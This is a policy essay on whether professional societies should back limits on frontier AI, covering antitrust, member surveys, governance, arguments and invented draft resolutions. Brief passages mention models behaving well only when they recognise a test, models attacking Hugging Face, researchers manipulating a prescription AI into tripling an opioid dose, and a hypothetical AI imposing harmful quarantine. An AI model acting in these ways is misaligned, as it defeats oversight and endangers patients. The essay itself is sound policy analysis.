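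Technical standards raise a similar problem. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep a plastic product out of its code. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. If the IEEE wrote a standard for the safe development of frontier AI, companies that used the committee to shut out a competitor would risk antitrust liability. The IEEE could still write a strict standard if the process were fair and each requirement had a technical reason.

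Under these cases, the sponsor of a resolution should address it to Congress and leave out any instruction to members. A resolution that "urges Congress to authorise a suspension" is protected petitioning, but one that "urges members to decline such work until Congress acts" risks an antitrust complaint and gives opponents an easy reason to refer the whole text to the lawyers. A society that wants to help researchers who refuse dangerous work could instead ask Congress to protect them from dismissal.

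## What do members want, and how can they press their society?

Nobody seems to have asked the members of a large computing, medical or legal society whether they want governments to limit frontier AI. Surveys of AI researchers come closest. Many respondents took the possibility of a disaster seriously, but in AAAI's 2025 survey only a minority wanted to halt research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members who want limits can press their society in several ways, from changing its constitution to refusing to review papers for it. Members got what they asked for in two of five well-known disputes about other subjects.

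### What AI researchers say in surveys

AAAI received 475 responses to its survey for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of respondents worked in universities and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Another 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

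RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that a "smaller, yet notable" group of respondents wanted researchers to stop work on AGI until they know how to control it fully. Most respondents either did not support a halt or thought that nobody could enforce it. A society would need to know how many gave each answer, because members who think a halt is wrong will probably vote against any text at level 4 or 5 of the position scale, while those who think it is unenforceable might well support level 4, at which a society asks governments to develop the verification methods that enforcement would need.

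Respondents also chose between two priorities for the field. According to van der Weij, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Preferring the first option doesn't imply support for limits, since most AI companies would say they want an acceptable balance too. And 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, which gave them less reason to want a halt. These responses predate the events of 2026, so opinion may have changed considerably.

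The sample for any one subject may also be much smaller than 475, because people could skip subjects. AAAI (2025) states that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are consistent with about 160 respondents, a third of the sample. Of those who answered, 61% named regulation as a key strategy for safety, fewer than named technical research (72%) or education (74%). Their most common ethical concern was misinformation. People who chose to answer questions about safety probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

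A larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, covers the whole field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports forecasts made in 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked about machines that could outperform humans at every task without help, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

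In Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi noted that respondents were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. They broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved a higher priority. A society that reflected these views accurately would ask for more safety research, which is level 2 at most.

Neither survey shows what the members of a particular society think. AAAI's respondents come closest, but they chose to take part. The AI Impacts sample includes people who belong to no society, and it leaves out most of the ACM's members, who teach, study or write software and have never published a paper on AI. Neither sample represents doctors or lawyers.

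A society could poll its own members. The July 2026 issue of Communications of the ACM (2026) describes a survey of the society's demographics that drew more than 110,000 responses, so the ACM can clearly reach its members. Its leaders would learn more from one question about a level 4 text and another about a level 5 text than from either existing survey. Campaigners should probably ask for such a poll only if they are prepared to lose it, because AI companies could quote the result too.

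### Why experts sign letters they disagree with

A campaigner might instead look for members who have already signed an open letter, but this can be misleading. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found this when they asked early signatories of FLI's 2023 pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper that was not peer reviewed, they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. People who answered may differ from those who did not, but the interviewees read and approved what the paper said about them.

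Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signatory had not read the whole letter, which was about 600 words long.

They signed the letter mainly to get attention. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on the list to give it public impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, did not think a thousand signatures would make a difference, but hoped they would prompt regulators to act. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Vardi valued it as a first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

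Most of the interviewees did not share the fear of catastrophe expressed in the letter either. They were more worried about false information, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. All of them thought that AI was developing too fast and needed some regulation, but they disagreed about how much. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry but none that would inhibit research.

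These people can all sign the same letter because each has to agree only once, and nobody expects to carry out the text. A resolution is harder because Koppel, Perilli and Barto would each want to amend it, and each amendment could lose the other two's support. Members also know that a society's staff may quote its policy to legislators for years, so a person who signed a letter just to start a debate could reasonably vote against the same words in a resolution. Conversely, some people who refused to sign the letter might support a narrower resolution.

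The interviews suggest that many friendly members would support a statement that AI is moving too fast, but they give much less evidence about whether those members would support a particular limit on training. The sponsor of a resolution should therefore show them the exact request before counting on their votes.

### Why computing societies are hard to move

AI researchers do not have one society to press. In his 2024 column in Communications of the ACM, Vardi compared worries about AI to worries about climate change, which individuals cannot deal with by acting alone, and asked whether the AI community was capable of collective action. He was doubtful, partly because the field is split among so many bodies:

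- The ACM has a special interest group on AI, but the group does not sponsor the major AI conferences. Vardi wrote that there is a general sense that the ACM "lost" AI years ago.
- AAAI runs a large conference of its own.
- The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence belongs to a separate society, and attempts to bring it together with AAAI have failed.
- NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that more than 13,000 people attended in 2023, has its own foundation.

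Vardi searched the NeurIPS call for papers for the word "risk". He found it once, in a warning that submissions breaking the rules risked removal.

Because of this division, no single resolution could represent the whole field. But it also gives campaigners several places to try, and one success would make the next easier. AAAI may be the more natural starting point, since its members know the subject and many of the ACM's do not. Its conference is also very international. Nearly 20,000 of about 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference came from China, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*. Authors are not necessarily members, but a society with that many Chinese contributors would find it awkward to ask only the US Congress for a limit, and might be well placed to ask for an international one.

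#### Employers and sponsors

Vardi also described a "deeper chasm" between universities and industry. He argued that academics are comfortable with the ACM's code of ethics, which requires computing professionals to support the public good, while companies usually focus on profit. By November 2025 he thought the problem was worse. AI researchers felt unable to steer a field driven by Silicon Valley's money, and he cited press reports that some researchers were negotiating pay packages of $250 million. Meanwhile, federal money for academic computing research was likely to shrink.

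A researcher's employer is a poor guide to their views on limiting advanced AI. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked for the companies that a slowdown would affect, and many academics take money from those companies, use their models or hope their students will find jobs there. A campaigner who assumed that professors would vote for limits and company staff against them would probably be wrong about a large minority of both.

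Companies also support the societies directly. Google funds the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour. This does not seem to have done much to silence critics. The ACM gave the award to Barto two years after he signed the pause letter, and two other winners, Bengio and Hinton, signed FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence. But honouring a critic is easier than adopting the critic's position, and the ACM's officers would surely think about Google before endorsing a limit on the company's training runs.

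#### A society that depends little on its members

In a July 2026 editorial, James Larus, the editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, argued that the ACM had become a publisher and was no longer really a professional society. Membership had been static for three decades while computing grew enormously. He wrote that the ACM rarely took positions on important topics, that the few it published had not influenced public debate, and that he had not seen its name in the recent arguments about the future of AI.

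To support this, Larus wrote that in 2024 memberships brought in $1.4 million of the ACM's total revenue of $25.2 million, and its digital library brought in $19.3 million. On these figures, the budget would hardly suffer if every member left. But they probably exaggerate his point. Full members pay $99 a year and students $42, so 100,000 members should pay at least $4 million even if nearly all of them were students. His source, an article on the finances of the ACM's publications, may count only part of the dues.

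The general point is still plausible, and it means that threatening to cancel a membership will put little pressure on the ACM. Larus added, however, that unpaid volunteers produce its conferences and journals, and that it would be in serious trouble without them.

In the same issue, Vardi asked the ACM's new leaders to start a deep conversation about what it means to advance computing as a science and a profession. His main evidence was the anxiety of doctoral students, who worry about research funding, scarce academic posts and AI systems that write code. These students might welcome slower AI development, but Vardi did not propose it. He suggested a task force like the one the ACM set up in the 2000s to study the movement of jobs abroad. A member who wanted the ACM to discuss limits on AI could ask such a task force to put them on its agenda, which would be much easier than getting a resolution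 passed.

Members who want a public debate have few other opportunities. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, pointed out that the ACM holds no annual meeting for the whole community. Members therefore have no meeting at which to propose a motion to everybody.

### Votes by the members

Members elect the ACM's leaders, but few of them vote. The 2026 candidates for president received a total of 4,941 votes. Vardi's *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members* puts the membership at about 100,000, so turnout was around 5%. Elisa Bertino won the presidency by 747 votes. Lydia Tapia won one of the two open council seats, finishing 15 votes ahead of Yunyao Li.

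A few hundred organised members could decide such a contest. Opponents of limits could organise too, and the AI companies employ enough ACM members to do it. Winning a seat would also influence the ACM's position on AI only indirectly, because its policy committees write its texts on the subject. But asking every candidate for a view on limits would take almost no effort, and the answers would be public.

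Members of other societies have tried to vote on the issue itself. In the late 1960s Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, wanted the American Physical Society to discuss the Vietnam War, but its magazine would not print his letter about it. He proposed amending the society's constitution to let members vote on resolutions about public questions. In 1968 the members rejected the amendment by nearly three to one.

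Schwartz had asked members to accept not only a vote on Vietnam but future votes on any subject, so even a physicist who hated the war could object in order to keep politics out of the society. A campaigner for limits on AI would be wise to use whatever route the rules already provide, even a slow one. The defeat still had some effect. Schwartz and others soon founded a more radical group, later called Science for the People, and the society created a forum on physics and society a few years afterwards.

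The American Mathematical Society went further in 1988, when it held a referendum on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Members resolved that the society would not support SDI and that nobody representing the society should help obtain SDI research money. They also voted for efforts to make mathematics less dependent on military funding.

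The vote did not stop SDI, and individual mathematicians could still take SDI money. But the members had asked for something their own society could do without Congress's agreement. Members of a computing society could do the same. IEEE-USA's members, for example, could ask it to stop urging the US government to invest more in AI until it also asks for the means to slow frontier development, a small step that the board could take the same day.

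A vote at a meeting is quicker to organise but easier to overturn. In January 2025, members at the American Historical Association's annual business meeting voted 428 to 88 to condemn the destruction of schools and universities in Gaza and US support for Israel's campaign. The elected council vetoed the resolution less than two weeks later, saying it fell outside the association's mission.

The supporters had a fair complaint, since they had won by almost five to one, but the council could reply that only about 500 of more than 10,000 members had voted. The council's argument about the mission would be weaker in a dispute about AI, at least at the ACM or AAAI, because the conduct of AI research is plainly part of a computing society's business. Low turnout would still be a problem, so a campaign that filled a meeting with supporters would do better to follow the vote with a ballot of all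 members, if the rules allowed one, than to rely on the meeting's result.

### Pressure without a vote

Open letters are the easiest tool to use, but a society can easily ignore them. In February 2025 the biologist Stephen Curry, who was not a fellow of the Royal Society, published one to the Society about Elon Musk, a fellow since 2018. Musk's public conduct and part in the Trump administration's cuts to science had angered many researchers. More than 3,000 people signed, including some fellows. The fellows met in March to discuss the matter, and the Society took no disciplinary action against Musk.

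The letter led the fellows to meet, which a quiet complaint might not have done. But most of the signatories had no vote in the Society and nothing it needed. A letter on AI signed by 50 fellows would probably worry the officers more than one signed by 3,000 outsiders, particularly if the fellows asked for a specific text and a date for the council to consider it.

Protest worked much faster at the IEEE in 2019. The US government had put the Chinese company Huawei on a list that restricted American exports to it, and the IEEE told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers. Chinese scientists objected at once. Zhang Haixia of Peking University resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with one of the IEEE's societies. The IEEE lifted its restriction on reviewers within about a week.

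The scientists who protested could withhold work that the IEEE needs, because they serve as its reviewers and editors, and it could not easily replace its Chinese ones. Larus described the same dependence on volunteers at the ACM. The protesters also had some luck. The IEEE had acted out of legal caution, so when the US Department of Commerce clarified that the rules did not require the ban, it could simply return to its practice of a week earlier.

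A demand to endorse limits on AI would be harder to win this way, because the society would have to adopt a new and contested position, and other volunteers might resign if it did. Refusing to review papers also harms authors who are not involved in the dispute. A more sensible use of the threat would be to get a hearing. Volunteers could, for instance, tell the ACM that they will not help to organise its next AI summit unless the programme includes a debate on pacing. Unpaid work for one's own society looks different from the boycott cases discussed earlier, which concerned agreements to withhold paid services from a market, but organisers should still get legal advice.

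### Starting a new body

Members who cannot persuade their society can found another one. Computing researchers founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) in the early 1980s because of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed US missile defence system. According to an earlier column by Vardi in Communications of the ACM, CPSR argued that nobody knew how to write software reliable enough for the system. This was a good subject for a professional body because the members knew more about it than the politicians did. CPSR later took up other questions about technology and dissolved in 2013, nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

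Vardi has asked the ACM to take over this work, and in 2024 he wanted one of the professional societies to convene the whole AI community to discuss its future. A former CPSR member commented under Vardi's column that he was ready to help. If CPSR had survived, campaigners would now have an organisation with more than four decades of experience in this kind of argument. Older societies are much less likely to disappear between crises, because journals, conferences and dues keep them going when nobody is worried.

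American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980 and kept it to one subject, the medical consequences of nuclear war. In 2007 it launched the campaign that helped bring about a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2018 the World Medical Association, a much older and more cautious body, urged states to join the treaty and named IPPNW among the groups it was supporting. So an established society can take up a newer group's demand, but this took decades, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

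Some of IPPNW's leaders have been bolder on AI than most medical associations. Two of them helped write the 2023 call for a moratorium on self-improving AI, though not in the organisation's name.

#### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The newest body of this kind is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in February 2025. About 700 people attended and many more followed online, according to AAAI. Its mission is "to ensure that AI systems are guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". The wording resembles the "formal safety guarantees" in the G7 academies' 2024 statement, but the mission does not commit IASEAI to seeking a law based on such a standard.

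Its second conference, in 2026, gave space to a far more detailed demand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with superintelligence. Their agreement would set two thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model:

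- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be prohibited.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval and monitoring.

By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much computation as the upper threshold. They set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more out of the same computation each year. Inspectors would also monitor any site with more than 16 advanced AI chips or their equivalent. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The agreement would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

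This is level 5, and much stricter than anything an established society has said about AI. The paper acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. IASEAI accepted the paper for a conference, but that does not commit the association to the plan, and a critic of the plan could presumably have presented there as well.

An AAAI member might accept the limit on training but object to the ban on research. Few members train models at that scale, but thousands work on algorithms that the ban could cover. Microbiologists had a similar fear about restrictions on gain-of-function research. A sponsor taking this proposal to an older society would do well to leave the research ban out of the first draft.

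#### Freedom or standing

A new body can take a strong position quickly because people join it knowing what it is for. But a legislator learns little from its endorsement, as with a campaign group's. If IASEAI called for a halt, opponents would point out that 700 people at a conference are a small part of the field. The same text from AAAI would be news, but AAAI's members would probably take years to agree on it and might weaken it before they did.

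People can belong to both societies, so the choice is not a stark one. Stuart Russell, who helped found IASEAI, also chaired the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI's report with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University. The chapter argues that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction have more in common than they think. Of those who answered, 56% wanted the two groups to coordinate better. The chapter also states that it would be "morally wrong to build AI that has a significant chance of wiping out humanity".

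AAAI published that sentence as the work of a panel and does not appear to have adopted it as policy, but members could ask its executive council to do so. The sentence sets no limit and names no company, so researchers could vote for it whether they think the chance is tiny or large. If the council refused even that, supporters of limits would know to spend their time elsewhere.

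## Which arguments could bring a society to support limits?

The AAAI panel based its sentence on the risk of extinction, which many members of a professional society would find a strange subject for a resolution. Campaigners have at least four other arguments: professional duty, public health, human control, and the familiar rule that a dangerous product should pass its tests first. The table gives the highest level on the position scale that follows from each argument.

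| Argument | Bodies it suits | Adopted text to build on | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional duty | ACM, IEEE | Their codes of ethics | 2 |
| Public health and prevention | AMA, WMA | The WMA's support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons | 4 |
| Human control and legal accountability | ABA | Resolution 604 | 4 |
| Suspension until stated tests are met | ACM, national academies | The ACM committee's statement on facial recognition; the G7 academies' 2024 statement | 5, more easily for deployment than for training |
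| Risk of extinction | National academies, AAAI | The British academies' 2023 joint statement | 5, if a limit would reduce the risk |

### Professional duty

In its code of ethics, ACM (2018) tells members to avoid harm and to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. They must report signs of danger, if necessary by blowing the whistle. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it frequently "or it should not be deployed". Where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system". In the IEEE's shorter code, members agree "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose dangers promptly.

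An engineer at an AI company could cite these clauses when refusing to release an unpredictable model. The ACM makes the member's own ethical judgement the final guide to whether to accept an assignment. But the clauses govern individual conduct, and another engineer who thinks the risk is small could take the same job in good conscience. The machine learning clause also concerns deployment, so a company could follow its wording while training ever larger models for internal use.

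Competition could supply the missing step. If careful engineers cannot slow their own company without handing the work to a rival, they can fulfil their duty only through a rule that binds everyone. With that premise, the argument reaches level 4. The ACM also gives members a duty to ensure that standards of care are developed where none exist. This clause was written for systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, so applying it to an unreleased model is a stretch, though not an absurd one.

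In a footnote to its 2020 statement on facial recognition, an ACM committee suggested that policymakers could use the core precepts of the society's code of ethics when deciding how to regulate the technology, even though the society wrote the code for computing professionals.

### Public health and prevention

Doctors would rather prevent a disease than treat it, and no health service could treat the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Armitage describes dangers of AI that a health official would recognise, such as altered patient records, sabotaged monitoring equipment and new pathogens. He also imagines an AI system that pursues a good goal by harmful means, such as imposing universal quarantine to control infection.

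The best precedent is doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, which the WMA eventually supported. Ira Helfand, a longtime leader of that campaign, has also signed the Physicians for AI Safety statement, according to Armitage's letter, which Deaton reprinted.

The argument for prevention leads naturally to level 4. A health department acquires laboratories and quarantine powers before an epidemic, but it doesn't quarantine anyone until it has a reason. A medical association could likewise ask for the power to slow frontier AI without claiming that it should be used now.

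Level 5 is harder because a limit could also cause deaths. If it delays a medical breakthrough by two years, some patients will die waiting. Doctors would need to show that slowing down prevents more harm than it causes, which they cannot do from public health alone. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats the danger of a rogue actor using AI to make a biological weapon as grounds for regulation, but that regulation need not include a limit on training.

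### Human control and legal accountability

Resolution 604 asks for both accountability and control, and the two support different policies.

The argument from accountability is enough by itself to support level 2. A company cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance cover. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra, so liability gives it too little reason for caution. Lawyers are well placed to explain this weakness to legislators.

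The argument for human control goes further. If the law requires human control, a regulator needs some way to check for it and some power to intervene when it is missing, so this is a request for level 4. The industry would find the principle awkward to oppose, since the American Bar Association's task force quoted Google's promise that its AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control".

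Under the AMA's October framework, a person or company should answer for a clinical AI system to the extent that they had power over it, understood its risks and could have prevented the harm, according to Kallur in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Applied to frontier AI, that rule would place most of the responsibility on the developer, who knows the most about the model and can stop its training.

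A duty to supervise an AI tool implies a limit on training larger models only if some AI systems would be impossible to supervise. Lawyers also have a duty to supervise paralegals, and it doesn't imply a cap on how skilled paralegals may become. The American Bar Association would have to rely on computer scientists for the claim that some AI systems would be impossible to supervise, and computer scientists disagree about it.

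### Suspension until stated tests are met

Members who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still support a suspension if they agree that the developer should prove a system safe before others bear the risk. In 2020 the ACM committee stated that nobody should deploy a facial recognition system unless its material risks to vulnerable groups, "or to society as a whole", could be sufficiently eliminated or remedied. The same statement about frontier AI would be a level 5 text for deployment.

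The argument is weaker for training, because nobody can test a model before a company trains it. No company could meet a rule that required a model to pass its tests before training. A legislature could instead require testing in stages. A developer would have to show it could control its current model before training a substantially more capable one. Drug companies similarly test a compound in animals before people, and in small trials before large ones.

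Staged testing would suit a technology that can do damage before its release, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did. But it assumes that evidence about one model helps the regulator judge the next, which may be false if the next model can do things the earlier one could not. A model might also behave well only because it recognises the test.

### The risk of extinction

Stuart Russell, quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, called superintelligence a technology that "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction". This is a clever way to present the argument to a society because members can rely on the developers' assessment instead of estimating the risk themselves. Some members will reply that developers exaggerate the power of their products. A national academy would be better able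 than a medical or bar association to judge whether this is true.

Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a large sacrifice. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit would reduce the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives on average. If the limit also delayed medical advances that would have saved 5 million lives a year, a delay of up to eight years would be worth it, even without counting future generations.

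If the work moves to a less careful developer, so that the limit reduces the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, the longest delay worth accepting falls to just under ten months. If the limit increased the risk, no delay would be worthwhile. The weak step in the argument is therefore the inference from "AI could kill everyone" to "this limit would make that less likely".

The answer also depends on how the catastrophe happens. *Extinction of the human species* describes three routes to a global catastrophe: AI in warfare, AI that speeds up other dangerous sciences, and loss of control over AGI. A limit on training would most directly address loss of control. It would do less about AI in warfare, because armies could keep using the systems they already have.

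### The case against limits

The most sympathetic objection to limits is that they could keep AI from patients who have no other care. In *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an emergency physician argues that many Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing" because they cannot afford or find a doctor. Only 1% of patients with heart failure receive the recommended drugs, and more than half die within five years. The US government is seeking AI that could manage the condition independently. The physician had recently joined a company that sells medical AI, but many patients do lack the care they need.

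Scientists can make a similar argument. The AAAI leaders pointed out that AI had revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins in two years, and they expected large gains in climate science, education and engineering.

Supporters of a limit on frontier training can reply that it would leave most of these tools in place. A specialised system predicted the protein structures, and renewing a prescription does not require superintelligence. Some existing tools also need better safeguards more urgently than they need more capability. The Los Angeles Times article describes researchers who manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. This reply is good but incomplete, because a more capable model might find a treatment years earlier. A society that supports a limit should admit that some patients could be worse off because of it.

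Researchers may also object on grounds of academic freedom, but a limit on the largest training runs would barely restrict most of them, as long as it did not also ban research on algorithms. Few universities can afford to train a frontier model, which is partly why the AAAI leaders asked companies to give academics access to theirs.

Other members doubt that advanced AI poses much risk. If they are right, a limit that applies only to models with specified dangerous capabilities would rarely stop a model, although companies would still have to pay for testing. A limit based on computing power would stop large models whether or not they were dangerous. Sponsors who want sceptics' votes should therefore prefer capability thresholds, even though capabilities are hard to measure.

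A country that slows down may lose influence to less careful developers elsewhere. *Pacing the Frontier* expresses this worry. The employees behind it included Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah, according to Finance.ua's *Понад 1000 співробітників OpenAI, Anthropic, Google і Meta закликали США уповільнити розвиток*.

The worry is a serious argument against a limit in one country, but a weak one against level 4, because governments cannot negotiate a shared limit without some way to verify it. Governments may still fail to agree, and a society would then have spent its effort on a power that no government dared to use.

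### Do doctors and lawyers know enough about AI?

The ACM and the IEEE both tell members to work within their competence. A doctor who applied that standard to public statements might decide to say nothing about superintelligence. Armitage replies that health professionals have the public's trust, experience in explaining risks, and practice in balancing innovation against safety when the evidence is uncertain.

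He is about half right. Doctors who campaigned against nuclear war did not have to know how to build a warhead, because Hiroshima had shown what one does to people and hospitals. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence. Medical knowledge can help describe an engineered pandemic, but it cannot show how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. Legal knowledge cannot show that either, though lawyers know a good deal about burdens of proof and the powers of federal agencies.

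A medical or bar association's lack of expertise in AI is a good reason to cite others on technical points, but a weak reason to adopt no position. Expertise would not settle the question, because AI researchers disagree about the risk, and many of those with the best access to frontier models have a financial interest in them. Whether everyone else should bear that risk is also partly a moral and political question.

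### Are they protecting their jobs?

The American Medical Association's record gives this suspicion some support. Its November 2026 policy would protect doctors from lawsuits when they reject an AI tool's advice. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. TechTarget reports that the AMA's August framework makes physicians responsible for helping to define which tasks must stay with them rather than pass to other health workers. That would protect doctors from competition by nurses as well as software.

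Members feel much the same. In the survey behind the American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 85% of physicians wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI. Nearly half strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Patients can misread a scan report, so this opposition isn't purely selfish, though it also keeps the work with doctors.

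One way to test such a policy is to ask whether the association would keep it if AI did the job better alone. The WMA's demand for a physician in the loop has no exception for that case, so it looks protective of physicians' jobs. The AMA's October framework does better on this test because it lets an AI system gain authority as the evidence improves. The August framework also includes the promise that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". The June policy on insurers is mixed because it guarantees work for reviewing physicians but also protects patients from automated refusals.

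A limit on frontier training would be an odd way to protect medical jobs, because state laws on who may practise medicine could protect doctors better and more easily. A limit might also hurt doctors, since most of them find AI useful in their work. Still, it would delay the systems most likely to replace professionals, and a programmer or a junior lawyer might vote for it for that reason alone.

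Opponents will mention any selfish motive for supporting a limit, even though the motive does not make the argument wrong. Sponsors should therefore keep liability, pay and professional monopolies out of any resolution on frontier AI.

### Two draft resolutions

Both drafts below are invented examples, and no society has proposed or considered either one. The medical draft is written for the AMA's House of Delegates and reaches level 4.

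| Draft text | Purpose, and the objection it answers |
|---|---|
| RESOLVED, That our American Medical Association recognise severe harm from advanced AI, including harm from loss of human control, as a threat to public health; and be it further | This establishes why the subject belongs to doctors. "Severe harm" lets delegates who doubt the risk of extinction vote in favour. |
| RESOLVED, That our AMA urge Congress to commission an independent scientific assessment of whether developers can control frontier AI; and be it further | Doctors lack the expertise to judge this, so they ask for a body that has it. |
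| RESOLVED, That our AMA urge Congress to fund methods of verifying frontier AI development, and to create the legal power to slow it, in cooperation with other countries where possible; and be it further | This is the level 4 request. International cooperation answers the objection about less careful developers. |
| RESOLVED, That our AMA not seek, under this policy, to restrict AI tools already in clinical use or medical research that does not train frontier AI; and be it further | Patients keep the tools they have, and most medical researchers can carry on as before. |
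| RESOLVED, That our AMA take no position under this policy on physicians' liability, payment or scope of practice. | This makes it harder to accuse doctors of protecting their jobs. |

The sponsor should resist any attempt to delay the legal power until the scientific assessment is finished. Congress could take years over both, and the power would be useful whatever the assessment found about today's systems.

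The computing draft is for the ACM's US Technology Policy Committee. It reaches level 5 but applies only to automated AI research that fails a test.

| Draft text | Purpose, and the objection it answers |
|---|---|
| The Committee finds that no generally accepted standard of care exists for using AI systems to build more capable ones. | This draws on the ACM's code. Members can agree with it even if they doubt that a catastrophe is likely. |
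| The Committee urges Congress to fund tests of whether people can monitor, correct and stop such systems, including tests for systems that behave differently under evaluation. | Some members will say that nobody can test for control reliably. This makes better tests part of the request. |
| The Committee urges Congress to require a frontier developer to suspend automated AI research with any system that fails these tests, until independent evaluators confirm that it passes. | This is the limit, with a clear condition for ending it. It asks Congress to act and does not ask members to boycott the work, which avoids the main antitrust problem. |
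| The suspension should not apply to safety testing, to research below a published capability threshold, or to existing products. | This protects academic research and the benefits people already get from AI. |
| The Committee urges the US government to seek equivalent rules in other countries that develop frontier AI. | A suspension in one country could hand the work to less careful developers elsewhere. |
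| The contributors to this statement have disclosed their financial interests in AI companies. | Critics may suspect a conflict of interest in either direction. Both codes of ethics expect openness about such conflicts. |

The computing draft's main weakness is that it stops nothing until the tests exist. The committee could instead ask for a suspension until Congress has approved the tests, much as it did for facial recognition. That would be safer if the danger is close, but it would halt the research for an unknown period, and probably fewer members would support it.

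If the committee would not accept a mandatory suspension, it could ask Congress to *authorise* a federal agency to impose one. That would lower the draft to level 4. Deleting the suspension would leave a request for better tests and international rules, which is level 2.

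## What would an endorsement achieve, and what could it cost?

If the AMA or the ACM adopted one of these drafts, no training run would stop immediately. The text would matter only if other people then acted differently, and the society would have some influence over them but could command almost none of them. Voters might change their minds, legislators might find a limit easier to defend, members might refuse some kinds of work, and regulators or courts might borrow the society's standards.

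### Changing public opinion

The best evidence that a professional body can change what people do comes from the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every Czech doctor must join. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved vaccines. When the researchers asked 2,101 adults to guess that figure, the most common answer was 50%.

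In March 2021 a randomly chosen half of the adults saw three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, their estimates of doctors' trust in the vaccines were only about 5 percentage points higher than the other half's. But from July, when any adult could get a vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely to have had one, and the gap lasted until the study ended in November. Their group had 13–16% fewer unvaccinated people, a large effect for such a small intervention. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, however, reports that people who see a scientific consensus on vaccination are more likely to support it, but finds no evidence that the perception causes the support.

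The charts corrected a mistake about a real consensus, but there may be no consensus on AI to report. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about a catastrophe. This may only mean that worried people read more about safety, so it isn't a sound reason for campaigners to discount the sceptics.

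A society could still look for agreement on something narrower. If a poll found that most AAAI members thought nobody could reliably control a system that does automated AI research, and the public was unaware of their view, publishing the result might work somewhat as the Czech charts did. The effect on policy would probably be smaller, because a person can get vaccinated in an afternoon but can do little about frontier AI except vote or write to a legislator.

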